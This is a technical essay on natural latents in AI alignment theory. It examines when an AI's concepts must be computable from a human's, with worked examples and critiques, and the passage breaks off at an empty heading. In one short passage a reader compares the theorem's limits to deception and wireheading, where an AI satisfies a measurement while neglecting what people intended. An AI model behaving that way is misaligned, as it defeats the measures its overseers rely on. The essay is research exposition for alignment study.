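# Natural latents when a human and an AI observe different data

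## What a natural latent is and what the uniqueness theorem assumes

A natural latent is a hidden variable that explains why separate parts of the world are correlated, and that an observer can work out from any one of those parts alone. The concept comes from AI alignment research, where people want to know whether an AI's internal concepts have to match human ones closely enough for one side to compute its concepts from the other's. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that natural latents carry over between agents, assuming that both agents model the same data and assign the same probabilities to them. Both assumptions may well fail for a human and an AI.

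Suppose a human and an AI each build a probabilistic model of the same container of gas at equilibrium. Both models predict X1 and X2, the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated regions, one on the left and one on the right. X1 and X2 are observables, meaning variables that a model makes predictions about and that someone could in principle measure. The human's model also contains temperature, which is a latent because it is not one of the positions or velocities and the human has to infer it. A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the observables after averaging over its latents. If the AI has exactly the same predictive distribution as the human but can have any internal variables, must temperature be among them?

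Two models can make identical testable predictions with quite different internal parts, a difficulty Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularised it. The empirical evidence mostly favours convergence. Small children learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the candidate meanings before they hear it. Neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret, and engineers have had some success grafting parts of one network onto another. These observations show what usually happens, but Wentworth and Lorell wanted conditions that guarantee convergence.

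### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem uses four quantities from information theory. The entropy H(X) = −Σ P[x] log₂ P[x] measures uncertainty about X in bits, so a fair coin flip has entropy 1 and a constant has entropy 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after learning X, and it is zero exactly when Y is a function of X. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y, and I(X;Y|Z) is the same reduction for someone who already knows Z. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(P‖Q) = Σ P[x] log₂(P[x]/Q[x]) measures how badly Q fits the true distribution P, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

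A latent L satisfies mediation when the observables are independent given L:

P[X1, X2 | L] = P[X1 | L] · P[X2 | L]

L must account for all the dependence between X1 and X2. Rolls of a die of unknown bias satisfy this condition when L is the bias, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from another. The error in the condition is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and P(L)P(X1|L)P(X2|L), which equals I(X1;X2|L).

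A latent L' satisfies redundancy when each observable alone is enough to compute it:

L' = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour in a photograph, which a viewer can recover from any small patch of the bicycle's frame. Here there are two errors, H(L'|X1) and H(L'|X2), one for each observable. Wentworth and Lorell had already used entropy to define "determined" in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), but left open how this definition relates to others, such as the existence of a function that returns the right value with high probability. A standard inequality relates these two definitions. Someone who always guesses the most likely value of L' given X1 is wrong with probability at most half of H(L'|X1), so an error of 0.02 bits means they are wrong at most 1% of the time.

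A natural latent satisfies both conditions, exactly or within a stated error. Temperature does so approximately in the gas. Either region contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of it, which is redundancy, and molecular chaos makes the detailed states of distant regions nearly independent once the temperature is fixed, which is mediation. (In a container of variable volume the natural latent would be the pair of pressure and temperature.)

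Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Redundancy requires a deterministic constraint between the observables, f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, and mediation requires X1 and X2 to be independent given this shared value. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if some f1 and f2 meet both conditions. The table of joint probabilities then splits into separate blocks, with each value of X1 and each value of X2 belonging to only one block. X1 and X2 are independent within each block, and the natural latent is the block's label.

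Two single flips of a coin of unknown bias fail the test. All four outcomes are possible, so a function of the first flip always equals a function of the second only if both functions are constant. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two flips share about 0.08 bits of information, and a constant latent explains none of it. An error that looks small can therefore be as large as all the information the observables share.

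### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem concerns two different latents over the same observables. If L mediates between X1 and X2, and L' is redundant over them, then L determines L'. With the errors tracked separately, the statement is

H(L'|L) ≤ I(X1;X2|L) + H(L'|X1) + H(L'|X2)

In the exact case, mediation makes X1 and X2 independent given L, while redundancy makes L' a function of X1 and also a function of X2. If L' could still vary for a fixed value of L, then computing it from X1 would give information about X2, which contradicts that independence. So L' is constant for each value of L.

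*Natural Latents: The Math* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this by describing L as a pipe between the two observables. Information present at both ends must have come through the pipe. In the gas, let L be the temperature and let L' be whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C. Either region determines L', and so does the temperature. The theorem still holds if L includes extra information, such as the result of an unrelated die roll, or if L' answers a different question, such as whether the gas is hotter than 100 °C. L must contain at least everything the two regions share, even partially, while L' may contain only what they share fully.

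The approximate version follows from splitting the uncertainty about L' into the part that X1 can remove and the part that it cannot:

H(L'|L) = I(L';X1|L) + H(L'|L,X1)

Extra information never raises entropy on average, so the last term is at most H(L'|X1). For the other term, put X2 alongside L', which can only increase what the pair shares with X1, and expand:

I(L';X1|L) ≤ I(X1;X2|L) + I(L';X1|L,X2)

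The final term here is at most H(L'|X2), because L' cannot share more than its own remaining uncertainty. Adding the pieces gives the bound.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. Each diagram represents a way of factoring a joint distribution and has an associated KL error. One of their lemmas allows an extra copy of L' to be attached to an observable, which adds an error equal to the redundancy error for that observable. Applying the lemma once at X1 and once at X2 gives the sum above. They use the same redundancy error for both observables, so they write the sum as ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy).

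Three corollaries make up the uniqueness claim. Let L be a natural latent.

Because L is redundant, every other mediator M determines L and so contains at least as much information. In this sense, L is the smallest mediator. For example, the complete molecular state of the left region is a mediator, and the temperature is a function of it.

Because L is a mediator, it determines every other redundant latent R, such as whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C. L is therefore the most informative variable that each observable determines on its own.

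If two latents are both natural, each determines the other, so they are the same variable under different labels, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the conditions hold only approximately, each latent has low entropy given the other, at most the bound above.

The theorem extends to more than two observables, but the error bound in the 2025 paper grows with their number, so Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping them. For a die rolled 1,000 times, they treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other. This keeps the errors under control, and each half, unlike a single roll, is long enough to yield a good estimate of the die's bias.

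### The coin example

The paper works through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median of the flips, which is the majority result. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X1 and X2 are the two batches, the mediator L is the bias, and the redundant latent L' is the majority result in the first batch.

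Two of the three errors are zero. The flips are independent given the bias, so I(X1;X2|L) = 0, and the first batch determines its own majority, so H(L'|X1) = 0. The third error is the uncertainty about the first batch's majority given only the second batch. Wentworth and Lorell summed over all 1,001² pairs of head counts and got 0.058 bits. This figure is plausible because the two majorities are likely to differ only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range holds about 6 percent of the prior probability, and within it the uncertainty about the majority is at most 1 bit.

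The paper's common-error formula doubles the redundancy error and gives a bound of about 0.12 bits on H(L'|L). Treating the errors separately tightens the bound to 0.058 bits, an improvement that Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise. A normal approximation puts the true value near 0.041 bits, so the tighter bound is about 1.4 times the true value. The same approximation gives a redundancy error of about 1.84/√n bits for batches of n flips, which is 0.18 bits at 100 flips and 0.018 bits at 10,000.

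The majority result is a good redundant latent but a poor mediator. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information because each gives a fairly exact estimate of the bias, and the majority result accounts for less than 1 bit of this. A latent that records which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the frequency of heads is a better mediator, leaving roughly 1 bit of shared information unaccounted for. But frequencies near a boundary between tenths can fall on different sides of it in the two batches, which raises the redundancy error to roughly 0.4 bits. Finer divisions reduce the mediation error further but increase the redundancy error.

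### Translation between two models

Everything so far concerns latents over one joint distribution. To apply it to the human and the AI, let T be the human's latent and M the AI's. Suppose that both mediate between X1 and X2, each within its own model, and that the two predictive distributions are equal:

P[X1, X2 | human's model] = P[X1, X2 | AI's model]

Wentworth and Lorell call this equality Agreement on Observables. Under these assumptions, the human can guarantee that T is a function of M, whatever mediating latent the AI uses, if and only if T is a natural latent.

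The "if" half is the first corollary again, because M is a mediator and every mediator determines a natural latent. The "only if" half relies on the AI being free to use any mediator as its latent, including X1 itself, a raw record of every molecule in the left region. X1 is a mediator because it is constant once we condition on it, and therefore independent of X2. If T is guaranteed to be a function of every possible M, it must be a function of X1. The AI could equally have used X2, so T must be a function of X2 as well. Those two requirements are the redundancy condition, and the human's latent was already assumed to satisfy mediation, so T is a natural latent. The same argument works in the approximate case, since if H(T|M) is at most ε for every mediator M, then it is at most ε for M = X1 and for M = X2.

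Under these assumptions, the answer to the opening question is yes, in the sense that temperature must be computable from the AI's latent. Temperature need not be a separate item in the AI's model, and the theorem doesn't give a method for finding the function that computes it. When M is the raw record of the left region, that function is an average over kinetic energies, which someone still has to discover. Wentworth and Lorell make the same reservation about language, where speakers still have to work out which word goes with which latent. Translation also runs only from the AI's molecular record to the human's temperature, because the temperature doesn't determine the record. Both directions hold only when the AI's latent is natural too.

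### Noisy latents

Redundancy as defined above requires each observable to determine the latent almost exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's weaker 2023 definition required only that once one observable is known, the other adds almost no information about L, so that I(L;X2|X1) and I(L;X1|X2) are both small. Such a latent can remain uncertain even to someone who has seen both observables. A reader of one of their posts gave the example of a mirror that fogs and skin that gets goose pimples at much the same temperatures. After seeing the mirror, you can learn little more about the temperature from the skin, but the temperature is still uncertain. Two noisy natural latents can carry different noise, and then neither fully determines the other, so the clean statement about translation no longer holds. It therefore matters whether a deterministic natural latent that is nearly as good exists whenever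 a noisy one does. In the mirror example, the deterministic latent would be, roughly, whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs.

The answer is yes, but the first proof, in Wentworth and Lorell's August 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step, which Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found. A note in the forum version of *Natural Latents* still lists the problem as open, and *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes further attempts by Harwood and Gillen. In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux*, written with the help of language models. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has total error at most 1771 times that of any noisy latent.

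Contributors to the discussion soon reduced C to 698 and then to 96, and one of them proved that it cannot be lower than 1.948. Another had already independently written the conjecture in Lean and confirmed that the proof covers that version too. The size of C matters in practice because, if a noisy latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the original constant guarantees only that a deterministic latent exists with an error within about 1.8 bits, while a C of 96 brings that limit below 0.1 bits.

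The result bounds the sum of the errors. The stronger claim that some deterministic latent always mediates at least as well as the noisy one, with a redundancy error larger by at most a constant factor, is false. Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, supplied a counterexample in the same discussion. Let X1 be a fair coin flip and X2 a copy of it that is sometimes wrong. Let the noisy latent reveal X1 with a small probability λ and otherwise stay blank. This latent mediates slightly better than a constant does, and its redundancy error is proportional to λ. Any deterministic latent that matches its mediation has to be non-constant, which makes its redundancy error at least 1/λ times as large, and λ can be arbitrarily small.

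### Where each assumption enters

The translation theorem has four assumptions beyond the naturalness of the human's latent, and the proof uses each of them at a definite point.

1. Both models contain the same two observables. The human's latent equals f1(X1), and this is what allows it to cross over, because any model that contains X1 can compute f1(X1). If the human reads a thermometer while the AI tracks molecules, the two models have different observables and the theorem does not yet apply.

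2. Both agents divide the data in the same way. Mediation and redundancy are properties of a latent relative to a partition, the particular division of the data into X1 and X2. Divide the gas into left and right and temperature is natural. Divide it instead into all the positions and all the velocities, and temperature is no longer redundant, since the positions of molecules in an ideal gas give no clue to it. The parts may also lie apart in time. For a system observed now and again much later, the natural latent is whatever the system conserves in between, provided that everything else has had time to scramble. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some partition and do not derive one.

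3. Both agents assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2. The equation f1(X1) = f2(X2) holds with probability 1 under the human's distribution. The proof needs it under the AI's, because that is where M mediates, and equal predictive distributions are what carry it across.

4. The AI's latent mediates. An AI could hold a correct table of joint probabilities for X1 and X2 and no latent at all, or a latent that explains only part of the correlation. The term I(X1;X2|M) in the bound is then large and the guarantee lapses. One can still call X1 the AI's latent, but then the theorem amounts to the remark that temperature is computable from the data.

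Wentworth and Lorell describe their theorems as robust to approximation, but this robustness covers only mediation and redundancy. Mediation may fail slightly on either side, and so may redundancy, and the conclusion weakens by the corresponding number of bits. Agreement on Observables is an equality that must hold for every value of X1 and X2. The bound has no error term for it, and small disagreements can undo the guarantee.

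The equality applies only to X1 and X2, which need not be everything the two agents observe. The human and the AI may disagree about the rest of the laboratory or the universe, as long as they give the same probabilities to these two regions of gas.

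## The view that agreement about a small part of the world is enough

An AI may learn from data that no human has, such as infrared images or the positions of individual molecules. This is not an obstacle in itself if the human and the AI have to agree on only two observables, and Wentworth and Lorell require only that some such pair exist.

A reader raised the worry in a comment on *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a forum post on the same theory. AIs can learn from variables that humans can't learn much from, so the reader thought alignment would need a model of what happens when one mind has learned from all of the other's variables and more. The reply was that the existing model already allows for this, because the agents don't have to have learned from the same sources.

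The mathematics supports this view. Suppose the AI's model contains X1, X2 and a third observable Y, which comes from a sensor the human lacks. The theorem concerns only the joint distribution of X1, X2 and the AI's latent M. Averaging over everything else in the model gives this distribution, so Y drops out. M may include Y, as long as X1 and X2 are independent given M.

The averaging matters once the AI has read its sensor. If Y measures the infrared glow of the gas, the AI now knows the temperature, and its distribution over X1 and X2 is much narrower than the human's. The two no longer agree, but in the exact case translation still works. If the human's latent T is a function of M with probability 1, it remains one whatever the AI learns next, because learning never makes a probability-zero event possible. A reader of the forum version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper suggested using this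 to let the AI gather information about some future observables, after which the human could work out T from the AI's latent without seeing those observables.

The approximate case offers less protection. If H(T|M) is at most ε, a sensor reading that occurs with probability p can leave up to ε/p bits of uncertainty about T. If ε is 0.01 bits and p is 0.01, that is one bit, enough to lose a yes-or-no concept completely. The reply to the reader's suggestion also said that such updates would probably run into trouble because the theorem does not tolerate small disagreements.

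Requiring so little agreement limits the guarantee to latents that are natural over the chosen pair. If a human and an AI agree only about two regions of gas, the guarantee covers the human's concept of temperature but not their concept of a fair trial. Another reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* worried that this limit resembled the familiar problems of deception and wireheading, in which an AI satisfies the measurement and neglects what people wanted to measure.

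### Why one observable is too few

With many observables, the theorem still holds if the conditions apply only to some of them, as one reader of the 2025 paper noticed. The reader concluded that agreement on a single observable would be enough. The reply was that this is almost correct, but redundancy has to hold over at least two distinct observables. The graphical proof attaches one copy of the redundant latent to each of two branches, and a single observable provides only one branch.

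A counterexample shows the same thing. If X1 is the left region of the gas and X2 is left out, there is no dependence to explain, so a constant counts as a mediator. Temperature satisfies redundancy, which now requires only that the latent be a function of X1. The theorem would then imply that a constant determines the temperature, which is false. Counting the left region twice doesn't help, because a region is independent of itself only given a latent that fixes it completely. The only mediators would be full records of the region, so the theorem would be true but useless.

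When there is a second observable, the agents have to agree about how the two are correlated. Suppose a human and an AI both think each of two thermometers is equally likely to read "hot" or "cold", but the human believes the thermometers always match and the AI believes they are independent. They will offer the same odds on either thermometer alone, yet the AI does not need a concept of temperature. Their disagreement appears only in a bet on both thermometers together, since the human gives "both hot" a probability of one half and the AI gives it one quarter.

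X1 and X2 can be parts of a single region, such as the top and bottom halves of the left one. If the agents share more than two observables, they can use the pair with the smallest errors and ignore any observable they disagree about, because a latent that mediates over a whole set also mediates over every pair in it.

### Why two good predictors should agree

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* starts from two agents, Alice and Bob, who both basically understand how their environment works. Whenever they turn a question into a bet, their odds are roughly the same, but their models may look nothing alike. Alice might treat a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob uses a large neural network that has learned to match her predictions. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, Alice knows that those activations approximately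 encode the die's bias.

Probability theory has a classical result close to the expectation that competent agents will give similar odds. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two people who watch the same endless sequence of observations. The two may start with very different probabilities, as long as neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, reproduces Blackwell and Dubins's interpretation of the theorem, which is that both people are certain that, after enough observations, their probabilities for every future event will come within any chosen distance of each other and stay there.

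*Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture from QuantEcon, gives a modern proof that tracks the ratio between the probabilities that the two people gave to the data so far. If they expect different things next, the next observations will tend to move this ratio. Because the two agree about what is possible, the ratio eventually settles at a finite, positive value, and once it has settled they can no longer expect different things.

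Convergence can be slow. In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic initially gives a coin an 11% chance of heads and an optimist 89%, while the true chance is 65%. The lecture measures their disagreement by the largest gap between their probabilities for any event in the whole future sequence. This gap starts at 0.99 and is still 0.23 after 600 flips, although their probabilities for the next flip then differ by only about 0.01. It shrinks roughly as 5.85/√n, where n is the number of flips, so reaching 0.01 would take around 340,000 flips. The 1962 theorem doesn't strictly cover a coin with one exact bias, since both people give any exact value probability zero, but a different theorem accounts for this case. Two people who are each certain of a different bias never get closer.

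The assumption that both observers see the same data causes the most trouble for a human and an AI. Blackwell and Dubins warned that only predictions conditional on the observed past merge. If two people disagree about which of two coins someone is flipping, and neither looks at the flips, their forecasts for the thousandth flip differ as much as their forecasts for the first.

Two excellent predictors can disagree indefinitely, without either making a mistake, if one has data that the other lacks. For example, an AI with a high-speed camera might correctly call 99% of a machine's fair coin flips while the coin is in the air, and a human without the camera would correctly give heads a probability of one half every time. The theorem does apply to the probabilities that the AI would give from past flips alone, averaging over what the camera might show, and the partial-overlap reading needs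 only these. A Bayesian AI with a complete joint model has these probabilities automatically, but a neural network that has always had the camera on may never have learned them.

Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, gives a version that doesn't require the forecasters to agree about what is possible. Two forecasters repeatedly announce probabilities for the entire future, and a sceptic bets against each of them from a separate account. The sceptic can bet so that either the forecasts converge or at least one account grows without limit. Whenever the forecasts are far enough apart, the sceptic buys a contract from each forecaster that pays best on outcomes the other thinks more likely. Vovk measures the overlap between the forecasts, which is 1 when they are identical. Each round of betting that starts with an overlap below 0.9 multiplies the geometric mean of the two accounts by at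 least 1.11, so after 44 such rounds at least one account has grown more than a hundredfold.

This turns "competent predictors give similar odds" into a theorem, where a predictor is competent if nobody can get arbitrarily rich by betting against it. By that standard the human at the coin machine is incompetent, because anyone who uses the AI's forecasts to bet against the human will get arbitrarily rich. People should therefore expect to agree with an AI about events on which its extra data give it no lasting advantage in betting. Even for those events, the theorem gives no bound on how long agreement will take, and Vovk considers its purely asymptotic character a big disadvantage.

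### Agreement about signals and agreement about their cause

Two observers can agree completely about future data and still disagree about what produced the data. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) consider two people who watch the same sequence of signals, each either a or b, to learn whether the world is in state A or state B. In the standard model, both people know how often each signal occurs in each state and end up certain of the truth.

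Acemoglu and colleagues then add a small doubt about what the signals mean. Suppose one person is almost sure that the signals are right very nearly 70% of the time, and the other is almost sure that the figure is very nearly 71%. Each also allows a tiny probability that the signals are uninformative and could occur with any frequency in either state. If signal a turns up 70% of the time, the first person concludes that the state is A. The second expected a narrow range that excludes 70%, so they conclude that the signals are uninformative and keep their original opinion. If the two initially gave A probabilities of one third and two thirds, they stay about a third apart or more for ever, even as the initial doubt shrinks towards zero. Before seeing any signals, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

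A small doubt does not always cause lasting disagreement. In one family of examples, whether it does depends on how quickly the probability of surprising frequencies falls. The disagreement persists if the distribution has polynomial tails, as a Pareto distribution does, and vanishes if the tails are as thin as a normal distribution's.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because both people still forecast that 70% of future signals will be a. If X1 and X2 are batches of those signals, Agreement on Observables holds. But the state isn't a natural latent over them, because someone who has stopped trusting the signals can't infer the state from any number of further ones.

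The result does threaten the view if each agent has to infer the supposed observables. In the gas example, a human would have to infer the molecular positions from instrument readings, and an AI with different instruments may have to do the same. If the two trust their instruments to slightly different degrees, they could then keep disagreeing about X1 and X2. Instrument readings that both can check directly are a safer choice of observables.

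### What follows for a much better predictor

One reader of the 2025 paper drew a more ambitious conclusion. Mediation only has to hold within each agent's own model, so a limited human model can qualify. If the theorem also held when the two agents' probabilities were merely close, then in every domain where a superintelligence didn't predict much better than humans, some of its latents would have to approximately match human ones. This would be true even if the AI had enough computing power to extract more information from the data.

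The reply accepted this inference along with its condition, which the theorem as it stands does not meet.

The inference also needs a link between accuracy and agreement, because two forecasters can be equally accurate and still disagree. If a coin is fair, someone who gives heads 60% and someone who gives it 40% will be equally accurate on average. The link exists when the better predictor's distribution is the true one. Suppose a forecast's score is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so that lower is better. If the AI's distribution P is the true one and the human's is Q, the human's average score is worse by exactly D(P‖Q), the KL divergence between them. If that gap is 0.01 bits, P and Q differ by at most about 0.06 on the probability of any event. The score has to be for X1 and X2 together, because in the thermometer example separate scores would not show that one forecaster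 had missed the correlation.

Even if both gaps were filled, the inference would not apply in domains where the AI predicts far better than people do. People may well need the AI's concepts explained most in those domains.

### Why better sensors need not displace human concepts

An AI that can track molecules will still have to predict events on a human scale if it works with people, such as what a thermometer will read or whether a pan of water is about to boil. Let X1 and X2 now be the readings of two thermometers, one in each region of the gas. The human and the AI can both observe these readings, and both expect them to match. Whatever explains the match in the AI's model, even a full molecular record, must determine the temperature to roughly the precision of the thermometers. New sensors can add to what the AI represents, but they don't remove the correlation between the two readings.

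Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to scientific progress. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latents that explain all the interactions between those parts. Then any natural latent of the old theory over those parts can be computed from the new theory's latents. They hope this could let scientists check whether their concepts are likely to survive a change of theory, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity.

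They also give two reasons, which they present as intuitions and not theorems, to expect an AI to represent natural latents explicitly. A system that predicts some observables from others through a channel with limited bandwidth should tend to pass on the natural latent, because it is the smallest mediator. A system whose reasoning has to withstand the failure of any single input should tend to track what each input determines on its own, and the natural latent is the fullest summary of that. Both incentives are weaker for an AI with plenty of memory and reliable sensors, which could predict the second thermometer's reading from a molecular record without ever computing a temperature.

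The expectation also depends on what the AI has to predict. An AI that runs a chemical reactor entirely from molecular data, and never has to predict anything its operators can see, may share no pair of observables with them.

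## The view that concepts depend on what an observer can sense

If the operators of that reactor have no observables in common with the AI that runs it, the theorem gives them no reason to expect their concept of temperature in the AI's model. Some writers think this problem is general, because which concepts are worth having depends on the observer. Their main target is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide variety of minds will come to use the same concepts because the world itself favours some ways of summarising it. This hypothesis is broader than the theorem, so an objection to it may not apply to the theorem. Some critics deny an assumption of the proof, such as shared observables or shared probabilities. Others accept the theorem but dispute how many concepts it covers.

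### Different senses

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood describes two systems that explore the same world with the same goals, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white camera. The system with the colour camera may well form a concept of blue that the other lacks. Harwood suspects that, for any concept, changing what a system senses could keep the system from forming it.

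This view denies the theorem's first assumption, because the two models contain different observables. In a black-and-white photograph of the earlier bicycle, the natural latent is a shade of grey instead of a colour. A red frame and a green one can produce the same grey, in which case no calculation on the black-and-white image can tell them apart.

Wentworth replied that systems do not need similar senses, but that the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before their concepts converge. Humans can't see infrared, microwaves or radio waves, yet all of these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another reader pointed to Tadoma, a method by which deafblind people follow speech by feeling the speaker's face. In both cases the observers get the missing data another way, so they end up with shared observables. Wentworth is in effect predicting that capable observers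 will make the first assumption true for themselves. They need a suitable instrument to do so, and for most of history people had no concept of radio waves. An AI with a new kind of sensor could have concepts its operators don't for as long as they lack an equivalent sensor.

### Two kinds of argon

Physicists made a version of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Mixing two different gases raises their entropy by an amount that does not depend on how different they are, but mixing two samples of the same gas does not raise it at all. This abrupt change is called the Gibbs paradox, after the physicist J. Willard Gibbs. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) argues that Gibbs explained it in the 1870s, and that the explanation depends on what an experimenter can measure or control.

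Thermodynamic entropy is a constant times the logarithm of the number of microscopic states that fit the values of chosen large-scale variables, such as pressure and volume. Two experimenters who choose different variables can therefore correctly assign different entropies to the same gas in the same microscopic state.

Jaynes illustrates this with an invented element. Suppose argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an element nobody has discovered yet. Put one mole of A1 in the left half of a container and one mole of A2 in the right half, at the same temperature and pressure, and remove the wall between them. An observer without Whifnium sees argon mixing with argon and assigns an entropy change of zero. An observer who has Whifnium can tell the two kinds apart, and for this observer each gas has doubled its volume. Each mole gains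 R ln 2, where R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/K per mole, so the total is

ΔS = 2R ln 2 ≈ 11.5 J/K

This equals one bit of information per molecule. Before the mixing, the second observer could tell from a molecule's kind which half of the container it was in, but afterwards the observer no longer can.

The second observer can also extract work from the gas. A piston made of Whifnium lets A2 through and holds A1 back, so A1 pushes the piston as it expands. At 300 K this yields up to 1.7 kJ. A second piston, made of an element with the opposite property, yields the same amount from A2, for about 3.5 kJ in all. The energy comes from the surroundings as heat. To the first observer, the argon seems to finish exactly as it started while heat has turned entirely into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. A third observer, who knows that A2 is itself a mixture, could produce the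 same apparent violation for the other two, and Jaynes sees no end to this series of observers. The discovery of isotopes very nearly made the story real.

The mixed argon can be divided into a left and a right region, as in the earlier gas example. For the second observer, the natural latent includes the temperature, the pressure and the proportion of A2, because either region gives a good estimate of all three. The first observer's model has variables for temperature and pressure but none for the proportion. Jaynes stresses that anyone who keeps to the old variables will still correctly predict every measurement they can make with them. So far, the example only limits where the theorem applies, and the two observers can still translate temperature between their models.

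The pistons cause a more serious problem. Both observers can measure the heat that leaves the surroundings. Once the second observer starts using the pistons, it expects a loss of 3.5 kJ, while the first gives that loss a probability near zero. They now disagree about a shared observable, so the third assumption fails. Averaging over the AI's extra sensor worked when the AI only watched, but it does not fix this disagreement if the human's model leaves out what the AI can do. A difference in senses can therefore lead to a difference in probabilities once one side acts on what it senses.

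Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, conclude that arguments of this kind make thermodynamics relative to an agent's resources, and that the word "subjective" can be dropped. In Jaynes's example the resource is the Whifnium piston. An observer who believed in two kinds of argon but had no Whifnium would get no work out of them, so entropy isn't a matter of opinion.

### What the dynamics settle

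Shalizi and Moore (2024), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, also want to avoid making physics subjective. They object that if entropy were purely subjective, an ice cube would melt when somebody became sufficiently ignorant of it. This is a stronger argument against some of Jaynes's phrasing than against the argon example, where the molecules behave the same way whoever is watching and the observers differ only in what they can predict and control.

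Shalizi and Moore let the observer choose what to measure. Each measurement is a coarse-graining, a function that turns the full microscopic state into a less detailed reading, and repeated measurements give a sequence of readings. Shalizi and Moore put two histories of readings in the same group, called a causal state, if the probabilities of all future readings are the same after either history. The causal state keeps everything in the past readings that helps to predict later ones and discards the rest. Any other summary of the past that predicts equally well determines the causal state.

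This can reveal that an observer is measuring too little or too much. A ferromagnet's response to a magnetic field depends on earlier fields, so someone who records only the present field is measuring too little and must also keep track of the earlier ones. Measuring the magnetisation as well makes that history unnecessary. In some liquid crystals, rod-shaped molecules line up along an axis whose two ends are equivalent. An observer who records a direction along that axis is measuring too much, because which end they record is pure chance.

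Causal states are closely related to natural latents. Let X1 be the past readings and X2 the future ones. The causal state is a function of X1, and it mediates between X1 and X2, so two of the three errors in the theorem's bound are zero. The remaining error is the uncertainty about the causal state given only the future readings, which equals the entropy of the causal state minus the information it shares with the future readings.

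Shalizi and Moore give both quantities for a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature, whose internal energy fluctuates slightly. The energy has an entropy of 33.3 bits, and readings a millisecond apart share 28.9 bits, so the redundancy error is 4.4 bits. Rounding the energy more coarsely would bring the same trade-off as in the coin example. The complete molecular state has an entropy of about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, but states a nanosecond apart share only half of that, so the redundancy error is about 3.3 × 10²⁰ bits.

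Predictive efficiency is the shared information divided by the total. It is 0.87 for the energy and 0.5 for the molecules. An efficiency of exactly 1 would mean that the causal state was an exact natural latent over past and future. So even an observer who can see every molecule has a reason to track the energy, because a much larger share of what it records about the energy stays useful.

If a human and an AI agree on the readings and their probabilities, they will arrive at the same causal states, whatever else they disagree about. But Shalizi and Moore's construction takes the choice of readings as given, so it can't show that two observers with different instruments will choose the same ones.

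### Different scales

Physicists describe a gas by its overall temperature and energy, by the density and flow at each point, or by the motion of its molecules. Each description has its own regularities, which last for very different lengths of time. If the molecular state went on losing information at the rate just given, a complete record of it would be out of date in about two nanoseconds. Energy readings a millisecond apart predict each other well, but Shalizi and Moore note that readings of a gas's pressure and energy a year apart predict nothing about each other.

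An AI that models a gas at nanosecond intervals and a human who models it at one-second intervals can find different natural latents, because they divide the data differently. This violates the second assumption, that they share a partition. The problem disappears if the AI also models the gas at one-second intervals, but an AI that controls a very fast process might never need to.

In a stronger form of the argument, theories of large things are not simply limits of theories of small ones. Ray optics, which treats light as travelling in straight lines, predicts an infinitely bright edge wherever rays bunch together, as they do in a rainbow. Wave optics predicts a finite brightness and a set of fringes, sometimes visible as faint extra arcs inside the main bow. As the wavelength shrinks towards zero, the fringes crowd together instead of fading away. There are similar breaks between quantum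 and classical mechanics, and between general relativity and Newtonian gravity. Physicists had to rewrite Newton's theory in terms of curved space before they could state precisely how Einstein's theory reduces to it. If physics is a patchwork of theories, each with its own objects, then an AI trained only on quantum simulations may have no concept that corresponds to a chair.

However, the theorem requires only agreement about two observables, not smooth limits. Suppose one person uses ray optics, another uses wave optics, and neither knows whether a rainbow comes from fresh water or from sea spray, which makes a slightly smaller bow. Both expect the left and right ends of the bow to show the same radius. If their instruments are too coarse to detect the fringes, they can agree on the probabilities, and any latent the wave theorist uses to explain the match must determine the radius. With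 finer instruments, they will disagree about the fringes, which the guarantee does not cover.

The patchwork picture limits the theorem's scope more. A gas of molecules has a temperature, and so does the radiation in a hot oven, though their microscopic ingredients have little in common. The theorem can guarantee that an AI's latent determines the temperature in each case, using a different function each time, but not that the AI has one concept covering both.

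Most cameras record the band of light that human eyes can see, and people write mostly about things of human size. The convergence that researchers have measured among trained models comes largely from data of this kind, so it is weak evidence about a system trained at another scale.

### Different background knowledge

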